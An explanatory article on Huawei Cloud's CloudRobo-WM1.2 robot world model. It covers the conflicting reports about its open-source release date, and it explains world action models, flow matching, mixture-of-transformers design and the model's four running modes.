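# CloudRobo-WM1.2, Huawei Cloud's open robotics world model for Ascend chips

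## The announcement and the release

CloudRobo-WM1.2 is an AI model for controlling robots. It receives camera video and depth measurements, predicts how the scene around a robot will change, and generates the robot's movements. Huawei Cloud, the cloud-computing business of the Chinese technology company Huawei, developed the model, presented it on 16 November 2026 and released files for it on 30 November. The company classifies it as a world model, which TechNode's *Huawei Cloud plans to open-source its Ascend-based world model for robots* (2026) defines as a model that lets a robot anticipate what an action would do to the scene around it and use that forecast when planning a task.

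The first part of the name comes from CloudRobo, Huawei Cloud's platform for developing robot software, which it introduced in June 2025. The model is built for Ascend, Huawei's family of AI processors, which compete with Nvidia's. Huawei Cloud does not make robots. When it launched the platform, its chief executive at the time, Zhang Ping'an, said that it would leave robot bodies to its partners, according to TMTPost's *Huawei Cloud Unveils CloudRobo Platform for Embodied AI* (2025). Throughout its material, the company uses "embodied" to describe AI that acts through a physical body.

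Wu Xiaodong is president of Huawei Cloud's embodied product line and director of its Embodied AI Lab, the two units responsible for the model. Liu Liu is the lab's chief model expert. *华为云发布具身世界模型 基于国产算力昇腾进行训练* (2026), a report by the STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial outlet, on the portal Eastmoney (东方财富网), gives their titles. The senior figure on the programme was Zhou Yuefeng, a Huawei director and the chief executive of Huawei Cloud. He became chief executive in late November 2025, according to *刚刚，华为云一次发布了十几款AI新品* (2026) by the technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西).

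Huawei Cloud launched the model as part of its "Industry AI Dream Factory", a programme that groups its AI offerings by industry. Huawei Cloud had announced the programme's four zones, for healthcare, embodied AI, manufacturing and scientific computing, at a conference in Shanghai in June 2026, as Ziniu News (紫牛新闻) reported in *华为云发布Agentic AI系列新品 打造智能时代“硅基黑土地* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Cloud Launches 'Industry AI Dream Factory' and Open-Sources Embodied World Model* (2026) wrongly presented the programme as new in November.

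### From the notice to the files

On 12 November 2026, Huawei Cloud announced a live online event for 16 November, from 14:00 to 15:30 Beijing time, where it would present the Dream Factory's first "Ascend-native" world model, according to ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技), *华为首款昇腾原生世界模型发布会定档11月16日* (2026). "First" here means first within Huawei Cloud's own programme, and the notice makes no comparison with other companies. Zhou was scheduled to speak on what the company calls the "Agentic Cloud", followed by Wu presenting the model, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Huawei Cloud publie en open source CloudRobo-WM 1.2 sur GitCode* (2026), which drew on the Chinese technology outlet Pandaily. Le Fil Robotique is a French site on which an AI system summarises other outlets' news and no human reads the summaries before publication.

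At the event, Wu presented CloudRobo-WM1.2 and Liu explained its architecture and its uses in industry and retail. The STAR Market Daily and the fullest account of the event, Zhidongxi's *刚刚，华为首个具身世界模型来了！国产算力训出，拿下双冠* (2026), both quote Wu, not Zhou. Wu said his team had tried to bring AI into industrial models, self-driving commercial vehicles and robots, and had found that conventional machine vision fails when something blocks the view or when the camera or scene moves. Huawei Cloud also showed robots moving loads, cleaning burrs off bearings and stocking shelves in an unstaffed shop. Wu said the company would continue releasing new models in the first quarter of 2027.

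Press reports conflict on whether the model could be downloaded that afternoon, partly because they appeared at different times. TechNode wrote that Huawei Cloud "plans to" release and open-source the model. It published at 14:36 Beijing time, while the event was still running by the published schedule, and cited the company's event page, so "plans to" was a fair description of the agenda. The STAR Market Daily also used the future tense at 15:46, sixteen minutes after the scheduled end, reporting Wu's announcement that the company would open-source the weights and code. Zhidongxi gave 30 November as the date when Huawei Cloud would formally open the weights, the code for inference (running the finished model) and further training, and a guide to its pre-training practice.

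Other outlets wrote as though the model had already been open-sourced. At 16:57 the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) ran the headline *华为云“行业AI梦工厂”发布并开源昇腾原生具身世界模型* (2026). Most readers would take this to mean that the company had "released and open-sourced" the model, but according to the article's first sentence, the company released the model and *announced* that it was open-sourcing it. That evening a contributor to TMTPost's Chinese edition dropped the distinction in *华为云发布CloudRobo具身世界模型的同时也打出了三张底牌* (钛媒体, 2026), a piece with a promotional tone. ifeng Tech's *华为云发布昇腾原生具身世界模型CloudRobo-WM1.2* (2026) did the same the next day. By 20 November the claim had also appeared in English. ChinaTechNews called the model "newly open-sourced", based on a report in the state newspaper Securities Daily.

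The Chinese wording probably accounts for much of this. The verb 发布 can mean either unveiling a product or releasing it, and 开源, "to open-source", has no tense, so a headline that combines them can describe either a promise or a completed act. The reports that favour the completed act are also not independent of each other. One sentence, about a shared backbone network that produces "prediction-enhanced" representations, appears almost word for word in The Paper, TMTPost, ifeng Tech, Zhidongxi and the STAR Market Daily, most likely because they all drew on the same company text.

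The evidence favours the later date. Zhidongxi's account is the most specific, giving a day and a list of contents, and a reporter has little reason to invent a two-week delay. According to Le Fil Robotique's summary, Pandaily noted after the event that Huawei Cloud had supplied no download link and that neither weights nor a code repository were publicly listed, so Huawei Cloud only announced the model on 16 November.

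The best available date for the release is 30 November, though the evidence is limited. According to Le Fil Robotique's summary, Pandaily reported on 1 December that Huawei Cloud's documentation had been updated on 30 November. The documentation described two repositories on GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site, with three sets of weights and accompanying code under the company's own licence. The update does not show which day the files were uploaded, but its date matches the one Zhidongxi had published two weeks earlier, and the contents largely match as well. According to the same summary, the model was still in public beta, open to outside users but not yet considered finished by the company.

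### The terms of robot learning

Suppose a robot arm with a gripper stands at a table, two cameras point at the scene, and somebody types the instruction "put the cup on the shelf". The task is similar to the shelf-stocking that Huawei Cloud demonstrated, and it is enough to introduce most of the terms the company and its rivals use.

At any moment *t*, the arm's computer has the instruction *l* and an observation *o*, which consists of the camera images and the current joint angles. From these it must produce an action *a*, which gives a target for each joint and a width for the gripper. The rule it uses is the **policy**, π, so *a* = π(*o*, *l*). Engineers once wrote such rules by hand. Here the policy is a neural network that contains no explicit reference to cups. Training has adjusted its internal numbers until its outputs resemble the movements of arms that did the job.

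Running a large network for every small movement would be slow, so most current systems produce an **action chunk**, a short sequence of actions from a single run. If the arm takes 20 commands a second and a chunk holds 20 of them, the network needs to run only once a second. But if someone nudges the cup just after a chunk begins, the arm keeps reaching for the old position until the next run, unless the controller cuts the chunk short and requests a new one. Developers therefore have to choose between longer chunks, which save computation, and shorter ones, which let the arm react sooner.

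The size of an action depends on the **embodiment**, the particular body that the policy controls. An arm with seven joints and a gripper needs eight numbers for each action. Two such arms need sixteen, and wheels add more. Even when two robots use the same count, the third number may turn an elbow on one and a wrist on the other, so a policy that shelves cups well on the first could swing the second into the shelf. Developers who want one model for many bodies have to handle these differences. The Chinese robot maker Unitree, for instance, describes its open project *UnifoLM-WMA-0* (2025) as spanning several types of embodiment. Huawei Cloud cannot avoid the problem, because other companies make all the bodies.

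Training usually has two stages. In **pre-training**, the network learns from a large and mixed collection of data, such as video of people handling objects and recordings of many kinds of robots at work. The collection may contain no example of this cup or this shelf. The best mix is still an open research question. *pretrain_robot_only* (Wang, Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one of several models trained to compare mixtures. Each model had 600 hours of training data, which could include first-person video of people and recordings of real robots, and this one used only robot recordings. **Post-training** follows and is much narrower. A person might steer the arm through the cup task a few hundred times, and the developers would then continue training on those recordings until the general model suited this arm, these cameras and this shelf.

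Developers save a network's weights, its numerical values, in a file called a **checkpoint**. They can save one at any stage, and it matters which one they release. The documentation of *DW05 Base*, an openly available robot model, distinguishes a general checkpoint from a version for the RoboTwin benchmark, a set of simulated tasks that Huawei Cloud also used. Anyone who loads the general checkpoint to control a robot has to match its number of action values and its normalisation statistics, which record how the developers rescaled joint angles and gripper widths before training. With the wrong statistics, the software converts the network's output into the wrong angles, and the arm will miss the cup even if the network produced a sensible reach.

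The cheapest way to test whether the arm has learned the task is a **simulation**, in which a program computes the physics of the arm, cup and shelf and draws the images that the cameras would have captured. Nothing breaks, and thousands of attempts can run overnight. The usual measure is the **success rate**, the share of attempts that are completed. If the cup ends up on the shelf 89 times in 100, the rate is 89%, with a standard error from chance of about 3 percentage points (the square root of 0.89 × 0.11 ÷ 100), so a rival with 87 successes in 100 is not clearly worse. More attempts reduce this error but not the differences between test set-ups. *AHA-WAM RoboTwin2.0 Checkpoint*, which covers another model for the same benchmark, warns that results can vary with the version of the simulator, the split of tasks, the precision of the graphics processor and the random seed, the number that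 fixes chance details such as where the cup starts.

A success rate in simulation also doesn't measure how a robot handles a real cup that is wet or sits on a shelf somebody has moved. Developers can measure that on hardware, though doing so is slow and somewhat expensive. Any table that puts simulation and hardware results in the same column should always label which is which.

The world model adds prediction. Wu used a cup to explain the idea on 16 November, Zhidongxi reported. He said a robot should know what the cup is and where it stands, and should also anticipate how it will move after a push and whether it will tip over. A plain policy may have absorbed some of that knowledge without expressing it, but a world model has to produce a prediction, which training can compare with what happened.

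### The four claims

Huawei Cloud makes four claims about CloudRobo-WM1.2, namely that it is a world model, that it is native to Ascend, that it ranks first on two benchmarks and that it is open source. Each claim can be read modestly or ambitiously. A world model can learn by predicting scenes but skip the prediction when it controls a robot. "Native" may mean only that Huawei Cloud trained the model on Ascend chips, as the STAR Market Daily put it, or that engineers tuned everything from the lowest-level routines to the architecture for those chips, as TMTPost's contributor understood it. The first-place rankings are based on average scores of 88.98% on RoboTwin 2.0 and 81.7% on LIBERO-Pro 2.0, which ifeng Tech attributes to the company, and they depend on which other models are included in the comparison. The TMTPost piece praised how much Huawei Cloud was opening up, but also reported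 that only selected partners would get the training framework's code.

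## Robot models that predict the future and choose actions

Developers and reporters use "world model" for programs that only generate video, programs that forecast the result of a chosen action, and robot controllers whose training included forecasting. These programs differ in their inputs and outputs, as the example of the arm, cup and shelf can show. As before, *l* is the instruction and *o* is the observations, now including all those recorded so far. The next action chunk, *a*, covers the coming *H* steps, and *o′* is what the cameras and joint sensors will record during those steps. The notation p(*x* | *y*) means the probability of *x* given *y*.

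- World model: p(*o′* | *o*, *a*)
- Policy: p(*a* | *o*, *l*)
- World action model: p(*o′*, *a* | *o*, *l*)

A **world model** predicts what will happen after a given action. If the gripper closes on a cup and lifts, the cup may rise, slip or tip over, and the model assigns a probability to each outcome. The model does not choose the action, so a robot that has only a world model needs a planner, which can propose several action chunks, run the model on each and pick the one with the best forecast.

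A policy chooses an action without predicting the future. The probability form describes it more accurately than the earlier formula *a* = π(*o*, *l*), which allows only one action, because several actions can be reasonable. For example, a robot arm can pick up a cup by the handle or by the rim. Many current policies are **vision-language-action models (VLAs)**, which build on large networks already trained on images and text.

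A **world action model (WAM)** produces a forecast and an action chunk together. *WAMJET* (2026) places it at the overlap between policies and world models, and *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), a tutorial for roboticists, describes it in essentially the same way. The forecast and the actions must match. If the forecast showed the cup on the shelf but the commands left the arm still, the result would be bad even though each half looks reasonable alone.

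### Making video and movements out of noise

Even a short clip contains millions of values, so there are far too many of these probabilities to list in a table. Most current systems instead learn to draw samples, starting from random noise and removing it in steps. A common method is **flow matching**, which is closely related to the diffusion method used in many image generators.

Training starts from a real example *x*, which can be an action chunk or a piece of future video. The software mixes it with random noise ε of the same size:

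*x*ₛ = (1 − *s*) ε + *s* *x*

Here *s* runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the real example. The straight path between them has the velocity *x* − ε. The network *v*, whose weights are θ, sees only the mixture, the value of *s*, the observations and the instruction, and has to estimate that velocity. The training loss is its average squared error:

L = E ‖ *v*_θ(*x*ₛ, *s*, *o*, *l*) − (*x* − ε) ‖²

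The squared double bars add up the squared errors over all the values in the example, and E averages over examples, noise draws and values of *s*. *GigaWorld-Policy* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for both video and actions. Some papers let *s* run from the example to the noise, which flips the sign of the velocity.

Suppose a joint angle's correct value is 0.8 and the noise draw is −0.4. A quarter of the way from the noise to the correct value, the mixture is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1, and the correct velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. After training, the software generates an angle by starting at a fresh noise value and repeatedly adding a small fraction of the estimated velocity. Starting from −0.4, ten steps of 0.12 reach 0.8.

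The network uses several small steps because a single large step, though faster, can average different motions into one that fails. Suppose half the recorded arms reached left around an obstacle and half reached right. Pure noise doesn't show which way this sample will go, so the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average, straight ahead. A single full step would therefore send the arm into the obstacle. After a few small steps, the partly cleaned sample leans to one side, and the later velocities move it further that way.

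A WAM applies the method to both video and actions and trains on a weighted sum of the two losses. In post-training, Ye and colleagues weighted the action loss at 5 and the video loss at 1. The video part usually works on **latents**, compressed versions of the frames, because full images would require too much computation. Even so, video latents usually far outnumber the action values, and each denoising step runs the network again. Removing noise from video is often the main source of delay, although *WAMJET* notes that image encoding or data transfer can cause more delay on some systems.

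### Three designs

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting a WAM's job:

p(*o′*, *a* | *o*, *l*) = p(*o′* | *o*, *l*) × p(*a* | *o*, *o′*, *l*)

p(*o′*, *a* | *o*, *l*) = p(*a* | *o*, *l*) × p(*o′* | *o*, *a*, *l*)

In the upper line, the model forecasts the scene and then works out which movement would produce it. In the lower line, a policy chooses the movement and then a world model forecasts its result. The two lines agree when the probabilities are exact, but with trained networks they lead to systems that are slow in different places and fail in different ways.

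**Inverse dynamics** means working out a movement from the change it should cause. A system of this kind first generates video of, for example, a cup moving to a shelf, and a second network then infers the joint commands that would take the robot from each frame to the next. Developers can train the video generator on plentiful ordinary video and the second network on scarcer robot recordings. The weakness is that the second network relies on the video being correct. If the generated cup rises before the gripper has closed, no command can reproduce the scene, but the network still outputs one. Training can hide this problem, because the second network is usually trained on real future frames and receives generated ones only when the robot is operating.

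LingBot-VA 2.0, from the Chinese developer Robbyant, takes this approach with several changes. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one expert network that predicts the next visual latent and another that decodes the action leading to it. The system never has to render the frame. To prepare the model for imperfect inputs, the developers replaced the clean history frames with slightly noisy ones in half the training cases.

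LingBot-VA 2.0 also lets the robot move while the model computes. As the robot carries out one chunk of commands, the model predicts the scene at the end of that chunk and uses it to prepare the next. When the real observation arrives, the software replaces the predicted scene with it. Otherwise the model would keep building on its own predictions and could miss, for example, that a cup had slipped. This overlap, fewer noise-removal steps and faster code together cut the computation time for a chunk from 927 to 142 milliseconds. Each chunk holds 32 commands, so the developers report a rate of 225 commands a second. However, the model starts only about seven new chunks a second, and this rate matters more when the robot must react to a change, such as somebody nudging the cup.

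A **joint** design removes noise from the video and the actions together, so each can influence the other at every step. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) reports that the field has moved towards this design. Some versions give the video and the actions separate noise levels, which lets one network do three jobs. *HWAM* (2026) cites Unified World Models, a system from 2025, as an example. The network works as a world model when the actions are clean and only the video is noisy, and it does inverse dynamics when the video is clean and the actions are noisy. It works as a policy when the software leaves the future video as pure noise and removes noise only from the actions.

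DW05, from the robotics company Dexmal, appears to be a model of this kind. *DW05* (2026) describes a video backbone followed by separate experts for video, actions and value, where value means how promising the current situation is estimated to be. The July 2026 release did not include the value expert, which was left for later. In one example, the user requests nine video frames and 32 actions in four noise-removal steps, and the script saves the predicted actions alongside the visualisations. DW05 can also take actions as input and show their predicted result, so it is a world model in the strict sense as well as a WAM.

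A joint model must generate video as well as actions at every step, which takes time. Ye and colleagues timed Motus, a joint model from 2025, at 3,231 milliseconds per run on an Nvidia A100 processor. An arm that moves in one-second chunks would stand still for more than two seconds after each chunk unless it computed ahead. The predicted video and actions can also disagree. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) proposes carrying out the predicted actions and comparing what the cameras record with the predicted video. A good score means the video matches the result of those actions, which is a stricter test than whether it looks right.

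The third design uses future video **only as a training signal**. The clearest case is GigaWorld-Policy, from the company GigaAI. Its network has about five billion weights and started as Wan 2.2, an open video generator from Alibaba. Ye and colleagues let the part that produces actions use the current images and joint angles but never the future frames, while the part that predicts future frames can use the actions. This follows the lower line of the split above, so engineers can turn off video prediction without removing anything the actions depend on.

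The developers first trained this network on video alone, using roughly 10,000 hours of robot recordings and first-person human footage. They added actions in post-training on the target robot. For each chunk of 48 actions, the model learned to predict four future frames. In use, it normally produces only the actions, which takes 360 milliseconds on the A100. Physical Intelligence's VLA π0.5 took 225 milliseconds on the same processor.

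With the video off, a forecast can neither misdirect the arm nor correct it. Prediction can help only through its effect on the weights during training, and an engineer investigating a failed grasp has no forecast to inspect. Some systems compromise by running the video network only partway. For instance, *iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026) passes the internal features from a single run to the action network without finishing the picture.

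### Why prediction might help

The usual argument for training a robot model to predict images as well as commands is that images provide much more feedback. A one-second chunk for the seven-joint arm contains 20 commands of eight numbers each, or 160 numbers in total, while a single colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608. A policy trained only on commands can do well by memorising a few typical reaches, and Ye and colleagues argue that many do. A model that also has to predict the images gets feedback on where the cup went, whether it tipped and what the gripper hid. Video of people handling cups can supply this feedback too, although it contains no robot commands.

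A proper test of the idea removes the prediction and leaves everything else unchanged. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fast-WAM*, using a model that predicts video only during training. Without the video loss, its average success rate fell from 91.8% to 83.8% on RoboTwin 2.0 and from 97.6% to 93.5% on LIBERO, another set of simulated tasks. These averages are based on thousands of attempts, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance. The effect varied greatly between tasks. In RoboTwin's standard scenes, the success rate for handing a block from one arm to the other fell from 95% to 58%, while the rate for placing a can in a basket barely changed.

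The version trained without the video loss folded towels successfully only 10% of the time on a real robot. π0.5, a VLA with no future-video branch but with broad pre-training on robot data, performed best on this task. Without that pre-training, it did much worse than the models that had learned from video. Learning to predict video seems to partly substitute for robot data, so it is most useful to developers who have little of that data.

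Ye and colleagues found a similar gain on robot hardware. GigaWorld-Policy scored 0.60 (0.65 in the article's text) with no future frames in training and 0.83 with four, on a scale that gives half marks for some partly completed tasks. It scored 0.76 with one future frame and no higher with twelve. If this test used the same 80 trials as the main comparison, the error from chance is about 0.04 to 0.05, so the gain from predicting future frames looks reliable, but the best number of frames is still unclear.

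The same developers report that GigaWorld-Policy needed five demonstrations per task to match π0.5's performance with 50. This comparison is weaker evidence that prediction helps, because the two models also differ in their starting networks and earlier training.

A larger network might explain part of such gains, since a video branch adds weights as well as a training signal. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) compares four ways of adding prediction to a VLA. All four beat a version trained only on actions, most clearly on long tasks. In a control experiment, learning to predict the future contributed more to the gains than the extra capacity did.

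The case for prediction in training is therefore fairly strong. Researchers disagree about whether a robot should also generate predictions of the future while it works. Yuan and colleagues found little benefit, but Kapoor and colleagues found a large one on unfamiliar tasks.

### Realistic video can be physically wrong

The main objection is that a network can learn how a moving cup looks without learning what makes it move. Most video generators train on appearance, and a clip in which the cup sticks to the outside of a closed gripper may differ from a correct clip by only a few pixels.

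*Dream.exe* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making simulated robots copy generated videos. Eight video models, some in more than one version, generated clips from a starting image and a task. Software estimated the gripper's 3D path through each clip and converted it into commands for a simulated arm. The best model, SeedDance 2.0, succeeded 16.5% of the time across 101 kitchen tasks. In the failures, objects floated, grippers lifted things they had not grasped, and arms moved in ways their joints do not allow. Training Wan 2.2 further on robot footage made its clips look more like robot video, but its success rate stayed below 5%.

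Much of the shortfall comes from the measuring method. When the researchers fed recordings of successful simulated runs through the same software, the arm completed only 60.4% of the tasks. With exact depth from the simulator, it completed 98.1%. *RoboProbe* (2026) notes that, in general, the software that extracts the actions may cause a run to fail, rather than the video. SeedDance's 16.5% is therefore more fairly compared with about 60%, which is still a wide gap.

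Zhao and colleagues also report almost no correlation (−0.03) between success and physical plausibility as scored by two AI models. This is one of the least secure numbers in the paper, because it compares averages for only 11 model versions, and the plausibility averages all lay between 1.9 and 2.4. It also depends heavily on one generator, LTX 2.3, which the AI judges ranked first but which came last in execution. Without LTX 2.3, the published averages give a correlation of about 0.5. Zhao and colleagues write that human ratings confirm their pattern, but the human raters put LTX 2.3 last for physical plausibility, and their averages correlate with success at about 0.6. The result is better evidence that AI models judge video poorly than that correct physics is unrelated to success.

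Other tests support the broader objection. *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (2026) ran generated clips through an inverse dynamics model trained on real robots. Clips from the commercial generators Kling and Hailuo passed this test only 9.88% and 2.47% of the time, despite high scores for their video. However, the paper also found that its own scores, which include physical plausibility, rise with success on real robots. In *WorldArena* (2026), videos from the commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 looked best, but these models gained little on measures of robot interaction, where models built for robots generally did better.

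How much this matters depends on the design. A system that infers its actions from generated video will act on errors in that video, such as a floating cup. GigaWorld-Policy avoids this when its video generation is switched off, though it may have learned something false from bad predictions during training. For a model of that kind, the quality of a demonstration video is weak evidence of how well the model controls a robot, so it is better to measure task success.

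### Which of these are world models?

A plain video generator takes no action as input. It estimates p(*o′* | *o*), the probability of a future observation given the current one, often with a text prompt added. Its predictions therefore average over what people or robots usually do in similar scenes. Given a cup near the edge of a table, it may show a hand catching the cup because that often happens in videos. A robot can't use this average to compare the effects of a gentle push and a hard one.

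*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines world models broadly. The action input is optional, so a generator that predicts how a robot's surroundings develop is a candidate world model. The paper calls such a generator "plausible". It becomes "controllable" if it also predicts how different actions change the outcome, and "actionable" if those predictions measurably improve decisions or learning. This is a sensible way to keep the common usage of "world model" without implying that every such model has all these abilities. In the strict sense of the formula p(*o′* | *o*, *a*), which includes an action *a*, a generator with no action input is not a world model.

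*Qwen-RobotWorld*, from the cloud division of the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a model of the same name that takes actions in the form of sentences. A language network reads an instruction such as "pick up the red cup and place it on the shelf", and a video network generates the result, from two to four matching camera views if required. Alibaba converted joint angles, steering commands and walking directions into text descriptions so that one model could learn from robot arms, cars and navigating robots. The training data contained 8.6 million pairs of video and text. The model can also turn a video of a person doing a task into one of a robot doing it, which gives developers more training material.

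Zhang, Zeng and Zhang count language as the most abstract kind of action, so by their definition Qwen-RobotWorld is a world model. It is not a policy, because it outputs no joint commands, so another system would have to move the arm. Describing an action in a sentence is also imprecise, since two reaches that differ by a centimetre fit the same description even if only one of them knocks over a cup.

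Definitions of a WAM conflict over whether to include a policy that predicts the future only during training. The tutorial by Zhang, Zeng and Zhang defines a WAM by prediction "during inference", meaning while the model runs, but one of its four types of WAM uses prediction only in training. Wang and colleagues exclude a purely reactive VLA but include a model whose predictions shaped how its policy was learned. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also counts GR-1 as a WAM, although only its action output is needed at run time.

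Training is the better criterion for calling a model a WAM, because the experiments above show that prediction in training changes how well the robot works. The name then doesn't specify what the model does at run time. With its video off, GigaWorld-Policy computes p(*a* | *o*, *l*), as a VLA does. An operator can see the predicted result of a proposed movement only with the video on. If a developer deletes the prediction branch before releasing a model, users receive a policy that was trained as a WAM.

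Huawei Cloud describes CloudRobo-WM1.2 as both predicting and acting, so the term world action model fits it. It differs from Qwen-RobotWorld, which generates no movements, and from a plain VLA, which does not learn to forecast. TechNode's definition of a world model is stricter. WM1.2 would meet it only if it forecast the results of possible actions while the robot is working and used those forecasts to choose an action. Whether it does depends on how Huawei Cloud connected the shared backbone network to the part that produces the movements.

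## How CloudRobo-WM1.2 predicts scenes and generates movements

To make a robot arm push a cup to the back of a shelf, for example, CloudRobo-WM1.2 must turn images and depth measurements into an internal description of the scene, then produce the next action chunk, along with a forecast if the operator wants one. Huawei Cloud calls the description and forecasting Perceive-Predict-Act (PPA), and it calls the design that produces movements DualAct. The launch reports outline both but leave out much of the engineering, so this section draws on published models with similar designs to fill some of the gaps.

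### What the model receives and predicts

PPA combines colour video, semantic features, depth and point clouds, according to Zhidongxi. Colour (RGB) video of a cup shows its outline, and changes between frames show whether it is moving. Video from one camera doesn't show how big the cup is, because a small cup nearby and a large one farther away can cover the same pixels.

Depth removes this ambiguity by giving the distance to the surface at each pixel. A point cloud gives each visible point a position in space, which software usually calculates from the depth. If a pixel lies *u* columns to the right of the image centre, the camera's focal length is *f* pixels and the surface is at depth *Z*, the point's sideways position is

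*X* = *u* *Z* / *f*

For *u* = 100, *f* = 500 and *Z* = 0.6 metres, the point is 0.12 metres to the right. The vertical position is calculated the same way. Because these positions are in metres, software can merge the points from several cameras and measure the cup's height and the width of its base. Depth sensors often fail on glass and shiny metal, so colour video is still useful for these objects.

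Semantic features are lists of numbers that represent what each part of an image shows. They usually come from a recognition network, which produces similar numbers for a cup in daylight and the same cup under a lamp, so they can help a model apply what it learned from other cups. Zhidongxi's report doesn't identify the network Huawei Cloud uses.

Wu's example of a cup that may tip when a robot pushes it shows why one signal is not enough. A cup of weight *W* slides under a force of *μW*, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction between cup and shelf. It tips under a force of *Wb*/*h*, where *h* is the height of the push and *b* is the distance from the centre of the base to its edge. In a slow push, the cup does whichever takes less force, so it tips if *h* is greater than *b*/*μ*. With a base radius of 3 centimetres and a coefficient of 0.4, any slow push higher than 7.5 centimetres tips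 it.

The point cloud can supply *b* and *h*. Cameras don't measure friction, so the model has to estimate its effect from the look of the materials or from the cup's first movement. The model's predictions have to agree with this formula to be useful, even though the network doesn't contain it.

Huawei Cloud trains the model by comparing its predictions with what the sensors recorded next, a method Zhidongxi calls future multimodal prediction supervision. The targets probably include later values of the four input signals, although Zhidongxi's report doesn't list them. Wu said the aim was to take robots from seeing one picture clearly to understanding a 4K film.

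Depth and 3D targets may reduce the physical errors that video generators make. If a generated cup hovers a centimetre above the shelf, the video is wrong by only a few pixels, but in 3D every point on the cup is a centimetre too high. This is a reasonable argument for PPA, but the launch reports don't test it by comparing the model with a version trained on colour video alone.

The accounts in Zhidongxi and ifeng Tech and Le Fil Robotique's summary of the November files also omit the number of weights, the image resolution, the action horizon (the number of actions in a chunk) and the existing network, if any, that Huawei Cloud started from. The model card or configuration files on GitCode would normally contain these details. Anyone who has the checkpoints can also work out the number of weights from the file size, because the files use BF16, which takes two bytes per number. A 10-gigabyte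 file would hold about five billion weights.

### Two routes to a movement

DualAct is short for "Dual-path Unified Expert Training". On one path, the backbone that predicts the scene also outputs the actions. On the other, the actions come from an action expert, a smaller network connected to the backbone. TMTPost associates the backbone with precision and the expert with speed. Many comparable models have only the second path. For example, Yuan and colleagues' Fast-WAM uses the backbone to process images and an expert to output actions.

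On the fast route, Huawei Cloud's expert still depends on the backbone. Zhidongxi reports that the expert is based on a **mixture-of-transformers (MoT)**, a design that lets two networks exchange information in every layer. Both Chinese outlets compare the fast route to a knee-jerk reflex, which is misleading because that reflex bypasses the brain.

A transformer is a network that works on tokens, lists of numbers that each represent a small piece of the data. One token may stand for a patch of a video frame and another for one action in a chunk. The tokens exchange information through **attention**. Each token *i* has a query *q*ᵢ, and each token *j* that it can use has a key *k*ⱼ and a value *v*ⱼ. The result for token *i* is a weighted average of the values:

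*z*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ, where *w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₙ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₙ / √*d*)

*d* is the number of values in each query and key. A token gets a large weight when its key closely matches the query. Suppose an action token has scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 against patches showing the cup's rim, the shelf and the wall. The weights are then 67%, 24% and 9%, so the result comes mostly from the rim patch.

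An ordinary transformer uses one set of learned weights to compute the queries, keys and values for all tokens, while an MoT uses the backbone's weights for video tokens and the expert's weights for action tokens. The two groups interact only in the attention step, where an action token can use the keys and values of video tokens. GigaAI's *GigaWorld-Policy-0.5* describes a network of this kind, with one stream for current and future frames and another for the robot's joint state and actions. An MoT routes each token by its type, whereas a mixture-of-experts uses a learned router to choose a subnetwork for each token.

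The design saves computation because removing noise from an action chunk takes several steps, often ten, while the current camera image stays the same. *Foresight Without Seeing* (2026) describes a model that runs its video network once and reuses the stored keys and values in all ten steps to produce 32 actions, so only the smaller expert has to run ten times. If the backbone generates the actions itself, its much larger set of weights must process the action tokens in every step.

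An **attention mask** determines which other tokens each token can use. Fast-WAM's mask keeps action tokens from using the future frames, while a joint design allows it. WM1.2 can run with or without a forecast, but the launch reports don't describe its mask. An engineer would need that information to tell whether turning off the forecast affects the movements.

### One target for both routes

TMTPost reports that the two routes share an action target, meaning that training compares both outputs with the same recorded movement. The reports give no formula, but a loss of this kind would have the general form

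L = L_scene + α L_act(*a*_B, *a*\*) + β L_act(*a*_E, *a*\*)

L_scene measures the error in the predicted scene, *a*_B and *a*_E are the outputs of the backbone and the expert, and *a*\* is the recorded action chunk. The weights α and β set how much each route counts. With flow matching, each action term would compare velocities instead of finished movements, but the targets for both terms would still come from the same recording.

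The backbone and the expert share a training target, so their outputs have the same units and meaning, and one piece of control software can accept either. The shared target also trains the backbone on movements in addition to scenes, but the backbone and the expert can still choose different movements. If some recorded arms passed an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the backbone might go left and the expert right, and both would match the training data. If the controller switched from one output to the other halfway past the obstacle, the arm could hit it.

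Developers can choose the size of the action expert, which Huawei Cloud says can make post-training more efficient. Fast-WAM's expert, for example, has the same layer structure as the video backbone but uses only 1,024 numbers per token, so it has about one billion weights compared with the backbone's five billion. A smaller expert needs less memory and runs each step faster, but it may lack the capacity for fine two-handed work.

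Developers who resize the expert would also have to train it from scratch or derive its starting weights from another network, because weights saved for one size don't fit a network of another. In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) interpolated the weights of their video backbone to start a one-billion-weight expert. The launch reports don't give the sizes Huawei Cloud tested or the success rate for each.

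### The four running modes

The operator makes two choices. "Joint" produces a predicted scene and an action chunk, while "Action-only" produces just the chunk. "World Action" takes the actions from the backbone, and "Expert Action" takes them from the action expert. (The "World Action" setting is not the same thing as a world action model.) Together, the choices give four modes:

| | World Action: backbone, favours precision | Expert Action: action expert, favours speed |
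|---|---|---|
| **Joint** | Scene and actions. Suggested for development and debugging. 43.71 trillion operations. | Scene and actions. No separate cost reported. |
| **Action-only** | Actions. No separate cost reported. | Actions. Suggested for live operation. 3.99 trillion operations. |

The suggested uses and computing requirements come from TMTPost, which attributes the requirements to Huawei Cloud. The article gives a range covering all four modes, but it links the high figure to precision in the laboratory and the low figure to speed on the production line, which matches where the table places them.

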